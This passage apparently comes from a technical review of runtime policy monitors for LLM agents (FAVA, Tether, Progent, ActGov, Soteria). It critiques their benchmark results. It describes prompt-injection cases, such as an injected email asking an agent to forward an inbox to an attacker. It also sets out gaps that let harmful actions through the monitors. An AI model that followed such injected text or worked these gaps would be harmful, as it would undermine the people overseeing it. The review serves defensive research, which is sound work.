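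Tether's state doesn't record the path a label took, so a gateway would also need to keep a log to show someone that path.

Tether also handles scripts in more detail than FAVA's prototype, which treats a shell command as a single sink. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a local proxy. If the policy allows all the resulting actions, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. When a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes data flowed from the first to the second, even if it didn't.

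Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which some agents do only a software task and others also attempt something harmful. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked. In another 17, the agent had used a command, such as a recursive text search, that opens every file in a folder, including secret ones.

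This result covers only the runs that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope, which is a considerable restriction. They excluded runs that they couldn't replay, and kept the rest only if every action took place in the foreground, Tether could capture it, and Tether had a model of its effects. This left out background processes, database queries, and attacks that depend on the meaning of the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. Tether can block background processes and databases outright, but that would presumably stop some legitimate work too.

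They also refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks until it met their safety goals without blocking too many harmless runs. They set each task's labels from the description of the main task, without using information about the attack. Even so, the perfect score partly reflects fitting the policy to the test, and performance could be worse on new kinds of task.

On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave it Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% and blocked 3.5%. The comparison favours Tether somewhat, since they chose the runs based on what Tether can model. They didn't compare Tether with an SMT solver. The test suggests that a monitor can enforce a 24-rule policy on realistic coding tasks by updating and comparing labels.

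The rules could still contain a mistake. Sistla and colleagues wrote them in Lean so that they could prove seven properties before any agent runs. One is that an agent that starts without secret data will never get any into its context, however many allowed actions it takes. The proof is by induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that every allowed action preserves it. A language model drafts the proofs and Lean checks them, so a mistake by the model can't get a false claim accepted. If a property doesn't hold, the model looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it.

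Sistla and colleagues note that Z3 or a graph reachability analysis could do this job instead of the language model. The solver would then check the policy in advance, over every sequence of actions it allows, and the check before each action would still be a simple comparison of labels.

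## Should the solver run before every action or before deployment?

FAVA queries the solver each time an agent proposes an effectful action. Sistla and colleagues suggest using Z3 to check the policy once, before any agent runs. Other systems query a solver when the policy changes, or after an agent writes a plan but before it acts. Before deployment, a solver can search every situation the policy covers, but nobody knows yet what a particular agent will read. Just before an action, the solver can use the record of what the agent has read, but the query covers only one situation.

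### Checking each call without a graph

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes a system that queries Z3 before each call, as FAVA does, but keeps no graph of data flows. The paper tests it on an airline's customer-service agent from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy on matters such as cancellations and compensation.

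Someone who knows the rules first writes them as constraints in SMT-LIB, a standard text format for SMT solvers. The constraints refer to a tool's arguments and to facts that the agent can observe, such as the time of a booking. Each tool also has a schema, which lists the variables that need values and names the condition that must hold before the tool may run. Tools that the policy always permits have an empty schema and skip the check. When the agent proposes any other call:

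1. A language model reads the conversation and the tool's arguments, and gives each variable in the schema a value.
2. The checker adds those values to the policy, together with the condition for this tool.
3. Z3 looks for values of the remaining variables that satisfy everything.
4. If the answer is sat, the call runs. If it is unsat, the checker blocks the call and sends the agent an unsat core as an explanation.

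The agent may revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the user.

If a fact has no value in step 3, the solver may assign one that allows a bad call, so FAVA computes Seen beforehand. The schema also guards against this for the variables it lists, if the language model fills them in correctly.

Without the checker, about half of the agent's calls that changed the airline's records were invalid. The checker reduced that share to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall task success rose only slightly, but results became more consistent. The chance of completing a task in all k attempts fell by 26% between k = 1 and k = 4 with the checker, and by 40% without it.

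The remaining 29% may include mistakes that broke no rule. Winston and colleagues seem to count a change as invalid when it isn't one of the benchmark's expected changes, and an agent can book the wrong flight without violating the policy. Their figures don't separate such mistakes from violations that the checker missed.

Translating the policy was harder than running the solver. When a language model wrote the constraints directly, they contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. After receiving Z3's error messages, the model produced valid code, but only 50 to 60 lines, with many essential rules missing. A commercial tool from Amazon Web Services produced about 600 lines, which a language model acting as judge estimated to cover around 95% of the policy. Some of those rules were still too loose, so Winston and colleagues finished the translation by hand. One of the loose rules shows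 why it can help to run a solver before deployment.

### Checking the policy before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses Z3 only while preparing a policy. It describes each proposed call as a record with a fixed set of fields, each of which has a short list of possible values. For example, `arg_provenance` gives the origin of an argument, and `pending_obligation` is true if the run still needs the user's approval. A language model drafts rules over these records, using tool descriptions, attacks that got through earlier drafts, and examples of normal tasks.

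Z3 then checks the draft against safety assertions, which are statements that must hold in every situation. For each assertion, the query is

```
∃ r, v .  Domain(r)  ∧  Policy(r,v)  ∧  ¬Safe(r,v)
```

Here r is one combination of record values and v is a verdict, either allow or deny. Domain(r) means that every value in r comes from its permitted list. Policy(r,v) means that the policy's rules are consistent with giving r the verdict v, and Safe(r,v) is the assertion. The query checks whether the policy could ever give an unsafe verdict.

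In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' system, if a query returns sat, the solver gives a combination of values that shows the problem, and the language model revises the rules. Once every query returns unsat, an administrator reviews the policy, which is then frozen. During a run, ordinary code fills in the records it can compute directly, and a language model fills in those that require interpreting text. Ordinary code then applies the rules to the records, without a solver.

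Because the domain is finite, a program could try every combination instead. The paper lists nine example records. If each had four possible values, there would be 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of records, so a solver becomes more useful as the policy gets larger.

### A cancellation rule with only one direction

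The airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. The constraints from the Amazon tool allowed this but didn't forbid later cancellations. The example below leaves out the real policy's other grounds for cancelling, such as travel insurance.

Suppose a customer booked 30 hours ago and the agent proposes to cancel. The query before this call is

```
within_24h ⇒ allowed        the generated rule
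within_24h = false          the customer booked 30 hours ago
allowed = true              the condition for this call
```

The implication is true when its left side is false, so the solver returns sat and the cancellation runs. Every late cancellation would pass the same way. Because the gateway would be enforcing the rule as written, its log would show these calls as correctly approved.

To check the rule before deployment, someone writes the assertion "the policy never allows a late cancellation". The solver then looks for a case that violates it:

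```
within_24h ⇒ allowed        the generated rule
allowed ∧ ¬within_24h       a late cancellation that the policy allows
```

These constraints are logically the same as the ones above, and the solver again returns sat. This time, sat means the policy has a gap, and the solution describes it. Adding the missing direction, `allowed ⇒ within_24h`, makes both queries unsat.

The two checks differ only in the assertion, so the method depends on someone writing the assertion correctly. If the rule and the assertion were both based on the same misreading of the policy, the solver would find nothing wrong. Winston and colleagues had no such assertion and diagnosed loose rules by running the benchmark.

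For a rule this short, writing an assertion amounts to writing the rule twice. An assertion saves more work when it covers many rules. For example, "No outside text may choose the recipient of a payment" could apply to dozens of tools.

### Policies that block too much

A policy that denies every call satisfies any assertion that only restricts what the policy may allow. An unsat result from checking such an assertion is therefore evidence that the policy is safe, but not that it is useful.

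The tests of ActGov show this. Zhang, Peng and colleagues used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer prompt injection benchmark in which agents often need to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. They developed a separate policy for each benchmark using half of the attack cases, then tested it on the other half. Across four models, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases on AgentDyn and in none on AgentDojo. The table gives the results for one of the models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, including those from applying each policy to the other benchmark. "Tasks" is the share of tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

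| Policy | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.767 | 0.086 | 0.878 | 0.061 |
| developed on the same benchmark | 0.600 | 0.007 | 0.755 | 0.000 |
| developed on the other benchmark | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the policies stayed safe by blocking nearly everything. On AgentDyn, the agent completed about 46 of 60 tasks with no policy, 36 with the policy developed for that benchmark, and 6 with the policy developed for different tasks. An organisation that adds tools or takes on new kinds of work would presumably need to redevelop its policy, even though every earlier proof would still be valid.

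The near-zero attack rates are also only partly due to the policy, because this model resisted most of the attacks on AgentDyn without any defence. The policy cut successful attacks from about 24 to 2 of 280. The policies in the table also went through ten rounds of refinement and human review. In a fully automatic version with five rounds and half of the training cases, the attack rate stayed at or below 0.7%, but clean task completion on AgentDyn ranged from 0.283 to 0.533, depending on which model wrote the policy.

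*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) looked for rules that block legitimate work. Its compiler uses a language model to extract rules from a written policy, then checks them with ordinary code. One policy instruction was to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation, but the extracted rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication. A solver that checked each call against this rule would correctly refuse all of them, so no conversation could get past authentication.

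The compiler finds this error by comparing the tools that the rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition, and it removes any tool that appears on both lists. Similar comparisons catch rules that refer to an argument their tool doesn't have, or that require confirmation for a harmless lookup. Without a solver, these checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for τ²-bench's airline and 13% of those for its shop.

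These checks examine one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that block each other. Yu and colleagues constructed a pair in which each rule blocks the tool that would satisfy the other, and the checks accepted it. A search over the whole policy could find such a pair by starting with the tools available immediately and repeatedly adding the tools they unlock. Any tool the search never adds is permanently blocked.

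Another rule passed every structural check but reversed the policy's meaning. The policy for a telephone company required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without the gate had completed the task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A solver could have found the error too, but only if someone had asserted that a request about an overdue bill must be possible.

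The finished rules reduced violations among record-changing calls from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These results suggest that many faults in generated policies are simple enough to find with checks that take little computation. VeriGuard, an earlier system that Yu and colleagues compare with theirs, gives a stronger guarantee but requires more work. It generates policy code and uses a program verifier to prove that the code meets a formal contract, revising the code whenever the verifier finds a counterexample. A person or program still has to supply the contract, and during the run a language model has to match the agent's data to the policy's arguments.

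### Checking each change to the policy

Fixing a policy in advance is awkward when the agent learns which tools it needs only during the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs only to search for that email. The list asks it to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com.

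In Progent, a language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as information arrives. Ordinary code matches each tool call's name and arguments against the current rules and blocks any call that matches none. The solver runs only when the model proposes a change. A change that narrows the set of permitted calls takes effect automatically, and any other change needs approval.

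Write Φ(P,t,x) for "policy P allows tool t with arguments x". This is true if at least one rule that allows the call matches and no rule that forbids it does. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if, for every tool and all arguments,

```
Φ(P′,t,x) ⇒ Φ(P,t,x)
```

To test this, the solver can look for an exception, which is a call that P′ allows and P doesn't:

```
Φ(P′,t,x)  ∧  ¬Φ(P,t,x)
```

If the query is unsat for every tool, the change only narrows the policy. Suppose the old policy allows Slack messages to anyone and the new one allows them only to Alice. The old policy already allowed every message to Alice, so the change takes effect. If the language model follows the injected email's instructions and proposes access to `send_email`, the solver finds a call that the old policy refused, so the change needs approval. An update that removes one permission and adds another also needs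 approval, because the new policy isn't a subset of the old one.

Comparing old and new rules is a better use of an SMT solver than following labels through a graph, because the rules can contain comparisons and text patterns. For example, suppose the old rule allows the agent to read paths that match `/project/.*`, and the new one allows `/project.*`. The new pattern drops one slash, so it also matches `/project-private/keys`. Testing a few paths could easily miss this, but a solver searches for a path that matches one pattern and not the other.

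Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can't grow between approvals, but their proof doesn't cover whether a person will approve the right changes. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, which would be manageable in many settings.

With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark with injected instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in those tests Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who accepted every request to widen the policy, so the solver's answer did not affect which changes took effect. The results therefore measure how well the language model wrote and updated the rules. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%.

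The solver also can't detect a policy that is too broad from the start. Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, compared with 46.5% without a defence. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks involved two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. The policy couldn't specify the recipient in advance, so it allowed payments to the attacker's account without any change to the rules.

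The rules from Yu and colleagues' own compiler stopped all the attacks in this comparison by allowing payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. They also blocked the legitimate payment in one of the two bill tasks, because the account number appeared only in the bill. Neither policy could handle that case well without information about whether to trust the bill.

### Checking a plan before the agent starts

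*Soteria* uses a solver after deployment to check an agent's plan before any tool runs. The agent writes the plan as a small program with steps, branches and tool calls, and Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3 internally, checks it.

One airline rule requires the agent to confirm that none of a reservation's flights has already been flown before cancelling it. Suppose the plan looks up the reservation, works out its age, and cancels if the booking is less than a day old. To check the plan, Soteria adds an imaginary log, which records the step, arguments and result of each call on each possible path. Dafny then has to prove the following at the end of every path:

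```
for every cancellation in the log:
  the log has an earlier flown-flight check
  for the same reservation, and its result was true
```

The plan contains no such check, so the proof fails. Soteria returns the failed rule to the language model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. If no revision passes every check, the agent continues with the plan that passed the most checks.

A provenance map handles rules about data. For each variable in the plan, it lists the tools whose results contributed to the current value. If `resv` holds the result of a reservation lookup and the plan sets `amount` to half of the reservation's price, the map links `amount` to the lookup. If the plan sets `amount` to 200 instead, the entry for `amount` is empty, and the plan fails a rule that refund amounts must come from the reservation's data.

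The map works like the data edges in FAVA's graph, but it covers every path the plan could take and is available before the plan runs. It is also less detailed, because each entry names a tool rather than a particular call. A plan that looked up two reservations and refunded one at the other's price could therefore pass this check. FAVA's graph has a separate node for each lookup, so it would at least record which lookup the price came from.

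Planning ahead also catches problems that no check of a single call can find. Dafny verifies that the branches at each step cover every case, so a plan that handled bookings under and over 24 hours old, but not exactly 24, would fail. Soteria can require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, and confirm that every successful path includes it.

The agent may depart from a verified plan, so Soteria checks each call again. It adds the proposed call to the real log and evaluates the rules on the actual values, without a solver. If Soteria blocks the call, the agent can return to the plan to find another way to finish the task.

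The tests covered 207 tasks from τ²-bench and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, while no other defence avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks. Soteria raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative.

The absence of violations shows that the monitor worked, but not that its written rules captured the policy, because those same rules define a violation. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, although their size is uncertain. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec, a monitor without plans, completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

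Another test on the airline tasks added Soteria's components one at a time. "Success" means the agent completed the task without a violation.

| Components | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| verification of the plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| reusable parts for plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
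| check before each call | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying plans removed only a few violations. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini and the reusable parts, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, so most of the 12 violations in the third row probably came from the agent departing from its plan. The check before each call made by far the largest difference. The test didn't try that check without a plan, so it doesn't show how much a verified plan adds once the monitor is running.

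### A leak that only a check during the run can find

In the status example, the policy forbids sending secrets over the network. Before deployment, Z3 can check the policy for exceptions by searching for an allowed action that sends secret data over the network. It returns unsat, which means that no such action exists.

But the same post can be safe in one run and leak a secret in another, depending on whether the agent opened .env before writing the summary. A check of the policy alone can't approve one post and refuse the other, because the policy is the same in both runs. FAVA's graph differs between the runs, so the solver refuses only the post that could contain the secret.

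Verifying a plan wouldn't be enough either. If the plan contained only the read of notes.md, the write and the post, the proof might be valid for the plan, but the agent could still open .env while carrying it out.

A system with a frozen policy could stop this leak if it had an accurate record of whether summary.md depends on a secret. ActGov records this kind of fact in `arg_provenance`, but a language model fills it in during the run. If the model sees an ordinary status report that the user requested, it may record the wrong origin. The rules would then allow the post, even though Z3 had proved them safe for every combination of records.

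Querying the solver before each call doesn't guarantee that the leak is caught. Winston and colleagues' method would also allow the post unless their constraints had a variable for the secret and the language model set that variable correctly. FAVA catches the leak because it tracks where data went.

### Combining the checks

Each design can miss errors that another one finds:

| What the solver checks | Example | What it can find | What it can miss |
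|---|---|---|---|
| an action and the graph of the run | FAVA | a forbidden flow in this run | a mistake in the policy |
| a call and facts from the conversation | Winston and colleagues | a call that breaks a written rule | a flow through earlier steps |
| a change to the policy | Shi and colleagues | a new permission | a permission that was always too broad |
| a plan | *Soteria* | a missing step on any planned path | a departure from the plan |
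| the whole policy | Zhang, Peng and colleagues | a situation in which the policy is unsafe | wrong facts during the run |

The checks are compatible, and Soteria already combines two of them. For a policy about data flows, it is natural to check the rules with a solver before deployment and compute the facts from a graph during the run. In the status example, the policy would use a record named `has_secret`. Z3 would prove that no allowed action has both `has_secret` and network access. Before the post, the gateway would search the graph for a path from a secret source and set `has_secret` accordingly.

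The proof before deployment covers every combination of records, including the one the gateway computes for this post. If that combination describes the post correctly, and the gateway's code applies the same rules that Z3 checked, any verdict the policy gives is safe. If a translation error makes the code differ from those rules, the proof does not cover the policy the gateway enforces.

In this arrangement, the gateway needs to query a solver before an action only when a rule involves unknown values or a choice between grants. The combination follows from the two designs, but neither FAVA nor ActGov tested it, so its effect on attacks and ordinary tasks is unknown.

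A proof about one policy doesn't automatically apply to the next version, but Progent's comparison of the two can show when it does. Suppose Z3 has proved that every call the old policy allows is safe. If the solver then shows that a change only narrows the policy, the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows, so the proof still holds. Only a change that permits something new needs a fresh check against the safety assertions, in addition to someone's approval.

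## How well did the method do in tests?

Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases and report that it made the right decision in 90.5% of them. It blocked 98.9% of the violations and allowed 57.7% of the harmless cases. Because 79.7% of the cases are violations, a gateway that blocked everything would be right 79.7% of the time. FAVA does better than such a gateway only on the 225 cases taken from ActPlane, and slightly worse on the other 576.

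### Where the cases come from

The largest group, with 359 cases, comes from *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour. The paper describes 356 tasks in which an agent uses a real file system, command line, browser and chat tool inside a sealed-off computer. The tasks cover eight kinds of risk, including privacy breaches, data loss and financial loss. In some tasks the user wants to do harm. In others the user is honest, but a simulated colleague or customer tries to manipulate the agent, or the easiest way to do the job is unsafe. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so.

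Another 217 cases come from *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions. The rules in its tasks come from several places at once, such as the system prompt, the user's request and the repository's own instruction files. Language models judge the agent's work against a checklist averaging about 33 items per task. The best model in the paper's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 86% of the items but met every requirement in only 28% of the tasks.

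The remaining cases come from ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues' system for enforcing rules on agents inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. ActPlane labels processes, files and network addresses, and can monitor what a script does after it starts. One of its rules blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the last change to the code.

FAVA's test uses 35 of ActPlane's public cases, which include flows between files, and 190 traces (recorded sequences of actions). To make the traces, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real repositories and had a coding agent write five traces for each. Two of the five obey the rule, and the other three break it through a direct tool call, a script the agent wrote earlier, or a file that looks harmless.

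### One decision per case

The main measure is the decision compliance rate (DCR), which is the share of correct decisions:

```
DCR = (violations blocked + harmless cases allowed) / all cases
```

A single decision is a coarse way to score an OpenAgentSafety task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count both refusing a task and completing it safely as good outcomes. In one of their tasks, the agent put an API key (a password for software) directly into a codebase because that was the quickest way to finish. A good gateway would block only that write and let the agent continue. The DCR gives such a gateway the same credit as one that stops the agent at its first step.

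FAVA's labels mark 303 of the 359 OpenAgentSafety cases as ones the system should block. When Zheng and colleagues ran an unprotected agent on 361 tasks from the same benchmark, it behaved unsafely in 106 of them. Both figures can be right because agents often fail before they reach the danger or avoid it by themselves. But the difference suggests that a "should block" label often marks a task that contains a danger even though the agent was not about to do harm.

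The OctoBench labels are harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues designed every task so that a capable agent could complete it, and checked that its instructions don't conflict, but FAVA's test labels 201 of the 217 tasks as cases to block. The label presumably refers to an action that would break one of the repository's rules, such as committing before the tests have run. If so, blocking is right only until the agent meets the rule's condition, and the DCR doesn't measure whether the agent finished the task.

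### Compared with blocking everything

The last column of this table is calculated from FAVA's published counts. Zhang and colleagues don't include a gateway that blocks everything among their comparisons.

| Cases | Total | Should block | Harmless | FAVA's DCR | DCR of blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentSafety | 359 | 303 | 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| OctoBench | 217 | 201 | 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
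| ActPlane Public | 35 | 20 | 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane traces | 190 | 114 | 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 801 | 638 | 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On OpenAgentSafety, FAVA scores the same as a gateway that never allows anything, and on OctoBench it makes four more mistakes than that gateway. Across both, FAVA allowed only 3 of the 72 harmless cases and 7 of the 504 violations. Ten cases picked at random would include about nine violations instead of seven, but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck.

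Zhang and colleagues say the low rate of allowed actions is deliberate. FAVA blocks actions by default when a task is sensitive or ambiguous, and they accept 69 wrongly blocked cases to catch nearly all the violations. That is a reasonable priority for an agent that can send payments or delete data, because one missed violation may do far more damage than several false alarms.

But the same priority favours blocking everything on these two benchmarks. Suppose a missed violation costs w times as much as a false block. FAVA's mistakes then cost 7w + 69, while blocking everything costs 72. FAVA comes out ahead only if

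```
7w + 69 < 72,   so   w < 3/7.
```

So FAVA would beat blocking everything only if a missed violation were less than half as bad as a false block. Across all 801 cases FAVA does much better, because blocking everything would produce 163 false blocks. FAVA stays ahead until a missed violation is about 13 times as bad as a false block.

The harmless cases in a safety benchmark are harder than most everyday work. In one OpenAgentSafety case, for example, FAVA blocked a requested apology that quoted an offensive remark. A gateway that fails on such cases might still allow an ordinary file edit, but the tests contain too few ordinary tasks to tell. Zhang and colleagues also attribute some of the false blocks to extraction errors, so policy alone doesn't explain the low rate of harmless cases allowed.

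*Same Action, Different Justification* uses matched pairs in which an agent takes the same irreversible action with the same tool, target and arguments. Only one action in each pair has a verified chain of causes leading back to a user request. A gateway that blocks everything gets no credit, because it doesn't distinguish the two actions in any pair. The paper reports that keyword filters did no better.

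The status example would make a good pair of this kind if the agent opened .env in only one of the two runs. A permission graph is mainly for telling those two posts apart, and a test made of such pairs would directly measure how well it does so.

### The perfect scores

FAVA made no mistakes on the 225 ActPlane cases, but the 190 traces among them provide little evidence that it can find violations. For these, FAVA receives evidence that comes with the benchmark and attaches it directly to the nodes that break a rule. In the status example, that would be like writing "secret" on the post itself. The solver then has no data flow to follow, so the score on the traces stayed at 100% when Zhang and colleagues removed the data-flow edges.

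The paper reports the traces separately, as a labeled diagnostic rather than a test of whether FAVA can discover violations by itself. The traces do show that the gateway acts correctly once it has the evidence. The overall DCR of 90.5% still includes them, and they account for 76 of the 94 harmless cases that FAVA allowed. Without the traces, the DCR would be 87.6%, compared with 85.8% for blocking everything.

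The 35 public cases are better evidence. FAVA blocked all 20 violations and allowed all 15 harmless cases. Without the graph's edges, its score fell to 42.9%, the same as it would get by allowing every case. This is the only part of the evaluation where following data through the graph clearly separates harmful cases from harmless ones, but it is also the smallest. A system with a true error rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 35 cases right.

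### The other defences

Zhang and colleagues compared FAVA with an agent that had no protection and with six defences. Two of these, AuthGraph and SafeAgent, had no public implementation, so the researchers wrote approximate versions.

The defences tended either to allow most violations or to block harmless cases. GuardAgent, which here consists of a safety policy in a prompt, allowed 191 of the 201 OctoBench violations. AgentSpec, which applies written rules during the run, allowed 189. A filter that looks for forbidden patterns in the text blocked all 56 harmless cases in OpenAgentSafety. Zhang and colleagues criticise the filter for blocking blindly, but FAVA allowed at most 3 of those cases.

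ActPlane was at a disadvantage in FAVA's test because it had to allow or block actions based on things it can't detect, such as whether a message has an approved recipient. Zheng and colleagues had themselves excluded 196 of the 217 OctoBench tasks because an operating system couldn't enforce any item on those tasks' checklists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that their results don't contradict the original ones.

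The two papers also use the name DCR for different things. On the 190 traces, ActPlane scored 55.3% in FAVA's test and 75.8% in its own. In ActPlane's test, the agent could continue for up to five more steps after a block, and a violation counted as handled only if the agent then complied. FAVA's test stops at the decision to block. ActPlane's 75.8% therefore can't be compared with FAVA's 100%, even though the traces are the same.

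The tests also gave AuthGraph tasks it wasn't designed for. It was designed to detect prompt injection by comparing two graphs. The first records where values seem to have come from. A language model produces the second from only the user's request and the list of tools, setting out which tools the task needs and where each sensitive argument must come from. A difference between the two graphs is a sign of injection. This works only if the user is trustworthy, as Wang and colleagues assume. In many OpenAgentSafety tasks, the harmful request comes from the user, so AuthGraph would treat it as authorised.

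Wang and colleagues report that, in their own tests on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut successful attacks from 40% to 1% while the agent completed 76% of its tasks. FAVA has no results on AgentDojo, and its results don't include a figure for completed tasks. The results for ActGov and Soteria do include one.

Zheng and colleagues show what such a test could look like on OpenAgentSafety. They ran the agent on each task with and without ActPlane, whose rules a language model had written from the task description alone. Of the 106 tasks in which the unprotected agent behaved unsafely, ActPlane stopped the harm in 78. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. These figures measure how agents behaved during the task, so they are closer to what an operator would want to know than a single label for each case.

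### Removing parts of FAVA

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of FAVA with one part missing. The last row again shows the calculated score of a system that allows everything.

| Version | OctoBench | OpenAgentSafety | ActPlane Public | ActPlane traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 90.8% | 84.4% | 100% | 100% |
| no labels | 7.4% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| no data-flow edges | 25.8% | 61.6% | 42.9% | 100% |
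| no solver | 25.8% | 61.6% | 42.9% | 100% |
| no gateway | 88.9% | 80.5% | 100% | 40.0% |
| allow everything | 7.4% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 40.0% |

Without labels, FAVA gets exactly the score it would get by allowing every case. This is expected, because the rules forbid a flow only when it carries a label. The drop is large because most of the cases are violations, and the same version would have scored well if most had been harmless.

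Removing the edges and removing the solver give the same four scores because neither version can follow paths. The first has no paths left in its graph, and the second replaces the solver with a local rule that doesn't follow them. Zhang and colleagues instead take the matching scores as confirmation that the solver is essential.

Replacing Z3 with a graph search, while keeping the same labels, edges and policy, would measure what the solver adds. The swap should make no difference to the results unless the tests used rules with real choices or unknown values, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe any such rules.

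On the traces, removing the gateway left nothing to stop the agent, so the score was again the same as allowing everything. The loss was 14 cases on OpenAgentSafety and only four on OctoBench.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues changed the language model that extracts the Permission IR and kept the graph validator and solver the same. The system worked with each model, but its accuracy depended on how well the model extracted the facts, especially on OctoBench, where the rules are often indirect. The main test used GPT-5.5, except for two OpenAgentSafety cases that its provider refused to process because of their content. DeepSeek-V3 handled those.

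### How many blocks came with a counterexample?

A block comes with a counterexample only if the solver returned unsat, not if the risk marking in the Permission IR caused the block. The paper's text doesn't include a breakdown of FAVA's 700 blocks by cause.

The test without the solver gives a rough lower limit on how many of FAVA's blocks came from the solver. On OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety together, the version without it made 223 fewer correct decisions than the complete system. The complete system allowed only three harmless cases there, so the weaker version can have lost at most three correct decisions by blocking harmless cases. It must have let through at least 220 of the 497 violations that FAVA blocked. If nothing else changed between the two versions, those 220 blocks came from an unsat answer and could carry a counterexample. The other 277 may or may not have come from an unsat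 answer.

The division matters because an explanation can change what an agent does next. Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane with and without messages explaining its refusals. On the 114 traces that break a rule, the agent complied in the end in 86 cases with the messages and 27 without them, although ActPlane detected about the same share of violations either way. But the number of harmless traces with a wrongful intervention also rose from 1 to 18 with the messages. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether FAVA's counterexamples help an agent or a person find a permitted way to finish the task.

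### Speed

Most of FAVA's delay comes at the start, when the language model reads the task and extracts the Permission IR. On OctoBench, extracting the Permission IR and building the first graph took 18.9 seconds on average. On the first ten runs from OpenAgentSafety, this initial step added an average of 8.75% to the agent's running time, and the checks during the run added another 0.3%.

Because the first delay happens once per task, it matters more for short tasks. At 18.9 seconds, it would add almost a third to a one-minute task but about 3% to a ten-minute task. Ten runs are too few to show much about how the delay varies.

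The solver itself is fast. Zhang and colleagues timed 607 policy checks, running each five times:

| Nodes in the graph | Checks | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 521 | 0.831 ms | 1.700 ms |
| 3–5 | 83 | 1.445 ms | 1.987 ms |
| 6–10 | 3 | 2.172 ms | 2.391 ms |
| all | 607 | 0.845 ms | 2.391 ms |

The graphs in this test were very small. None had more than ten nodes, and 86% had fewer than the four in the status example after the agent opens .env. A coding agent that works for an hour could easily produce hundreds of events.

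The number 607 matches the count of rules that Zheng and colleagues found their system could enforce in the repositories they studied. Zhang and colleagues don't say that they used those rules, but doing so would explain the small graphs. A graph made from one written rule needs only a few nodes, while a graph of a real run grows with every tool call.

Long sessions probably wouldn't make the solver slow, because the printed constraints are Horn clauses and a graph with a thousand nodes should still be manageable. A more likely problem is that labels have more chances to spread in a long session, until FAVA blocks nearly everything. The timing test doesn't measure this, and none of the other results show how accuracy changes with run length.

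### Replications and code

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of these results, public code for FAVA, or a later version with new tests. Other researchers have begun to cite the paper. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes FAVA in one sentence as concurrent work, and the paper on ACG by Wang and colleagues lists the FAVA paper in its references.

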